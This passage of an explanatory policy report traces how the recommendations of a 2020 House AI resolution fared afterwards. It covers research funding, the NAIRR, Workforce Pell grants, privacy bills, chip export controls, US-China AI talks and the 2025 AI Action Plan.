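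The revised text was slightly more open on regulation. The September version made existing regulatory frameworks the starting point for federal oversight of AI. In the December version, the starting point was "to review" those frameworks, which did not commit the House to building on them.

Hurd and Kelly had originally wanted agencies to release more government data to reduce bias in AI systems. The December text asks for a "broad range" of data to help train the systems, but that request no longer mentions bias. It is also the first version to ask for policies to identify the data that AI systems learn from and the data that systems used by government analyse. People need this information to check a system for bias, so the addition may be worth more than the phrase that the House removed.

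The last request, on regulatory sandboxes, became less detailed. The September version covered funding for agencies to temporarily approve, test and monitor AI tools in limited markets, while the December version mentions only testing. The finding on sandboxes is longer because it now defines them in general terms, as arrangements in which a company gets limited or temporary access to a market "in exchange for reduced regulatory uncertainty".

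## What became of six of its recommendations

### Hurd's plan for bills and a scorecard

In September 2020 Hurd said the separate bills to follow the resolution should be as narrow as possible, because narrow bills are easier to pass. According to the FedScoop report that Rep. Robin Kelly's office republished, he wanted every congressional committee to plan its own oversight and each relevant agency to help organise data, buy computing power and develop algorithms, instead of having a "Department of AI".

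Congress already had a scorecard like the one Hurd hoped for, but for information technology. The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) of 2014 gave agencies' chief information officers more control over technology spending. From 2015 the House Oversight Committee graded the main agencies from A to F on how well they complied, usually twice a year, using measures such as the number of data centres they had closed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had suggested the idea. In August 2020, for the first time, every agency passed. Hurd credited the grades, though agencies may also have improved for other reasons.

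An AI version of the FITARA scorecard would have been harder to build because the resolution, unlike FITARA, gave agencies no specific duties for the committee to check. GAO was already working on a framework for checking algorithms, which it published in June 2021. The framework gives auditors questions to ask about an AI system, but it does not grade agencies. It is unclear whether Congress has graded agencies on AI in some other way.

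Congress later passed laws on some of the resolution's subjects. It passed the two most important as parts of larger bills, putting the National AI Initiative Act into the annual defence bill and extending Pell Grants to short courses in a tax law.

### The National AI Initiative Act

The National AI Initiative Act came closest to turning the resolution's principles into law. It set up a White House office to coordinate AI policy and authorised more than $6 billion over five years for civilian agencies' AI work, mostly research. An authorisation permits spending, but Congress still has to provide the money each year. The Act also required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST published the framework in January 2023, and it covers bias and fairness, on which Hurd and Kelly had requested voluntary standards.

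The resolution cannot have been the source of the Act, however. In March 2020, six months before the September text, Eddie Bernice Johnson, the chair of the House Science Committee, introduced the bill with Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican. The House added it to the defence bill in July. Negotiators from the two chambers finished the combined defence bill on 3 December, the day before Hurd introduced the December text. The House approved the defence bill on 8 December, the day it adopted the resolution. President Trump vetoed the defence bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

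Johnson and Lucas each cosponsored a version of the resolution, so the two measures may resemble each other partly because they shared some supporters.

### Research spending

The research paper set a target of $25 billion a year for federal AI research, including defence, by fiscal year 2025. That year the government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Meeting the target would have required about $21.7 billion in defence spending on AI research, more than five times the paper's figure for 2020, so the government almost certainly missed it.

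Non-defence spending still more than tripled in five years, from almost $1 billion in 2020, provided that agencies counted AI research in the same way throughout. That satisfied the resolution's request for an increase of unspecified size. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended in its 2021 final report that non-defence funding double every year to reach $16 billion in 2025, about five times what the government actually spent.

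Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Not all of that was for research, but with so much private money it is unclear whether the federal target still matters. CSIS argues that public money is still needed because companies concentrate on late-stage research and products, and tend to underinvest in work that mostly benefits others, such as research on interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a submission to the White House, makes a similar argument, but CNAS helped write the 2020 research paper and so was largely repeating its own position. Even CSIS accepts that the commission's target "may no longer be feasible" while federal research budgets are shrinking.

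### The computing and data resource

Hurd and Kelly had asked Congress only to consider a national computing and data resource. Congress went further and, in the National AI Initiative Act, set up the task force that the BPC had proposed. The task force began work in June 2021 and in January 2023 recommended a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), at a cost of about $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, with computing time and other help from federal agencies and companies.

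The pilot gives researchers much less than the task force had planned. In June 2025 CNAS called it a "crucial first step" and wanted the foundation to expand it, but noted that it had only a fraction of leading companies' computing power. Later that year the foundation invited proposals for a centre to run the resource long term.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee in April, Chan (2026) said that academic researchers still lacked the computing power available to companies, which was the universities' original complaint. Chan described federal support as "fragmented" and asked for a more comprehensive programme.

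Most of the credit for the resource belongs to earlier efforts. Stanford and the other universities called for it in March 2020, and in June, before any of the white papers came out, members of both chambers introduced a bill to create the task force. Congress then included the bill's proposal in the National AI Initiative Act.

### Pell Grants for short courses

The Pell Grant proposal has had the clearest success, although the House dropped it from the December text. On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed Public Law 119-21, which extended the grants to courses of eight to 14 weeks and 150 to 599 hours of teaching. Most courses had previously needed to last at least 15 weeks and 600 hours. The new Workforce Pell grants took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Opportunities and Flexibilities for Registered Apprenticeship Sponsors to Utilize Workforce Pell* (2026).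 The law created a permanent programme, whereas Hurd and Kelly had asked the government only to consider a pilot.

A state's governor and then the federal Department of Education must approve each course. It must have run for a full year, meet a 70 percent threshold for completion and job placement, and lead to higher earnings. It must also provide a "stackable" credential, which Hurd and Kelly had wanted more degree courses to include. The largest grant is $4,310 for a 14-week course and $1,260 for an eight-week one, according to an analysis by the think tank New America reported in ABC News' *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training* (2026).

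So far few courses have qualified. At the end of August 2026 the Department of Education had approved only programmes that trained emergency medical technicians in Iowa and medical assistants in Indiana. By 24 November it had approved about three dozen programmes in eight states, according to *3 Michigan training programs pass first step for new federal grant* (Kozlowski, 2026). Michigan had received 42 applications and sent only three on for federal approval, because the other 39 did not yet meet the 70 percent requirement.

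Robert Kelchen, who studies higher education at the University of Tennessee, told the Associated Press that the slow start was "more a feature than a bug", because it gives officials time to keep out poor courses. Others worry that students will spend part of their lifetime limit of 12 semesters of Pell money on short courses and have less left for a bachelor's degree, which might raise their earnings more.

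The law also leaves out some of the training the BPC had in mind. Many "last-mile" courses came from providers without accreditation, and the new grants go only to students at accredited institutions. The final rule of May 2026 eases this restriction slightly by letting outside organisations teach a larger share of an eligible course.

AI was not the main reason for the change. Jim Hermes of the American Association of Community Colleges said the expansion had been a decade in the making and that worries about course quality had delayed it. Colleges are seeking approval for courses that train welders, truck drivers and IT support technicians, among others, though these do fit the BPC workforce paper's focus on non-specialists.

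The BPC still thinks the wider training system is inadequate. *'I don't know if we're ready'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a commission convened by the BPC called for a national talent strategy in March 2026. The commission wanted a White House council to coordinate more than 150 education and training programmes, on which federal agencies spend over $230 billion a year.

### A federal privacy law

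Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law. A bipartisan bill cleared the House Energy and Commerce Committee 53 to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. A 2024 successor did not get out of committee.

John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, made the latest attempt in April 2026 with the SECURE Data Act. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act* (2026), an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, traced the bill to a working group that the committee's Republican chairman had set up in February 2025. The committee held a hearing on the bill on 3 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). Supporters called it a sensible extension of the nearly two dozen state privacy laws. Opponents said it was weak and favoured companies over consumers (Law360, *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*).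 It was still in committee at the end of August (LegiScan, *US HB8413*, 2026).

Two old disputes that were blocking a federal law remain unresolved: whether it should override state laws, and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that break it. Hurd and Kelly avoided both in their resolution, so the House did not settle either one by agreeing to it in 2020.

Narrower privacy bills have done slightly better. By September 2026, members of the current Congress had put forward 49 privacy proposals, and two had become law, according to Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026). Captain Compliance sells privacy services, but the count comes from the privacy professionals' association. The TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act limits the sale of mortgage applicants'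 data. These two laws offer some support for Hurd's advice to keep bills narrow.

### Export controls and allies

The government has gone much further on export controls than the resolution, which called them important but did not ask for any. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment in 2023, the kind of cooperation CSET had recommended in the national security paper. The policy began before the resolution, when the first Trump administration kept the most advanced chipmaking machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, out of China.

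Chan told the House committee that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the short term by making large amounts of computing power harder to get. Chinese companies still stayed close behind American ones, probably partly through more efficient models, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. The controls also gave China a strong reason to make its own chips. The American company Nvidia held at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of it in 2025. Chan supports keeping the controls but thinks they may speed up the growth of China's chip industry in the long run.

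In 2020, CSET predicted that consistent enforcement would hold China to 65-nanometre chips. By 2023, a Chinese company was making 7-nanometre chips, which are far more advanced. This is not a fair test of the prediction, because CSET had assumed strict control of machines at the existing 45-nanometre threshold, while the 2022 rules mainly concerned production at 14 or 16 nanometres and below. Chan's account supports part of CSET's reasoning, since Chinese factories have to make their best chips on older machines, which wastes more chips and raises the cost of each one.

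The United States has since loosened some restrictions on China's access to AI chips and tightened others. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. More recently the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access, in which Chinese companies use chips that they do not own or import. CNAS dates the rule to 16 November, almost certainly in 2026.

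### Talks with China and Russia

The resolution called for engagement on both AI safety and crisis communications, and the September 2026 agreement between the United States and China closely matches that request. During Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

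The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China calls it an AI dialogue. The difference probably means little, since "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should be able to use the channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their models. But the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next round of talks was due in November. It had not taken place by the 17th, and it is unclear whether it happened later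 that month.

US and Chinese officials had already met for formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. By 2026 there was also a newer argument for cooperation. Chan pointed out that someone planning an attack could divide the work between American and Chinese models so that no single company saw enough to stop it. In 2020, CSET had been more concerned about military accidents and misread signals.

The September agreement does not include Russia, which the resolution also named. It is unclear whether the United States has any similar arrangement with Russia.

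### The question of influence

It is hard to show that the resolution caused any of this. Several of its proposals predated it, and many other people were calling for the same things. The National Security Commission in particular had more staff, an official mandate from Congress and specific spending targets. A short CSIS brief used the commission's targets to judge federal research spending and also cited a 2024 report by a House task force on AI. It did not mention the resolution, but one brief is weak evidence that the resolution had little influence.

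It is unclear whether any later law, official report or member of Congress has credited the resolution. It may have had effects that are hard to trace, such as persuading some members who worked on it to support later bills. Its influence would be easier to see on a proposal that few others were making. Hurd's most distinctive idea was probably the AI scorecard, but he and Kelly did not include it in the resolution.

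### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the closest thing to the national strategy that Hurd and Kelly wanted. Both the plan and the resolution treat American leadership as the main goal, and both support worker training, federal research, shared computing power for researchers, regulatory sandboxes and cooperation with allies. The plan predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It is firmer on export controls, and it calls for research on interpretability, which the resolution had dropped from its national security section. The two differ most on ethics. Hurd and Kelly included fairness and reduced bias in one of their principles, whereas the plan tells NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework and treats bias mainly as the risk that AI systems might promote political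 ideology. The plan also puts much more weight on removing regulation, and discourages states from passing strict AI laws. It does not call for a federal privacy law or propose safety talks with China, although the same administration agreed to such talks 14 months later.
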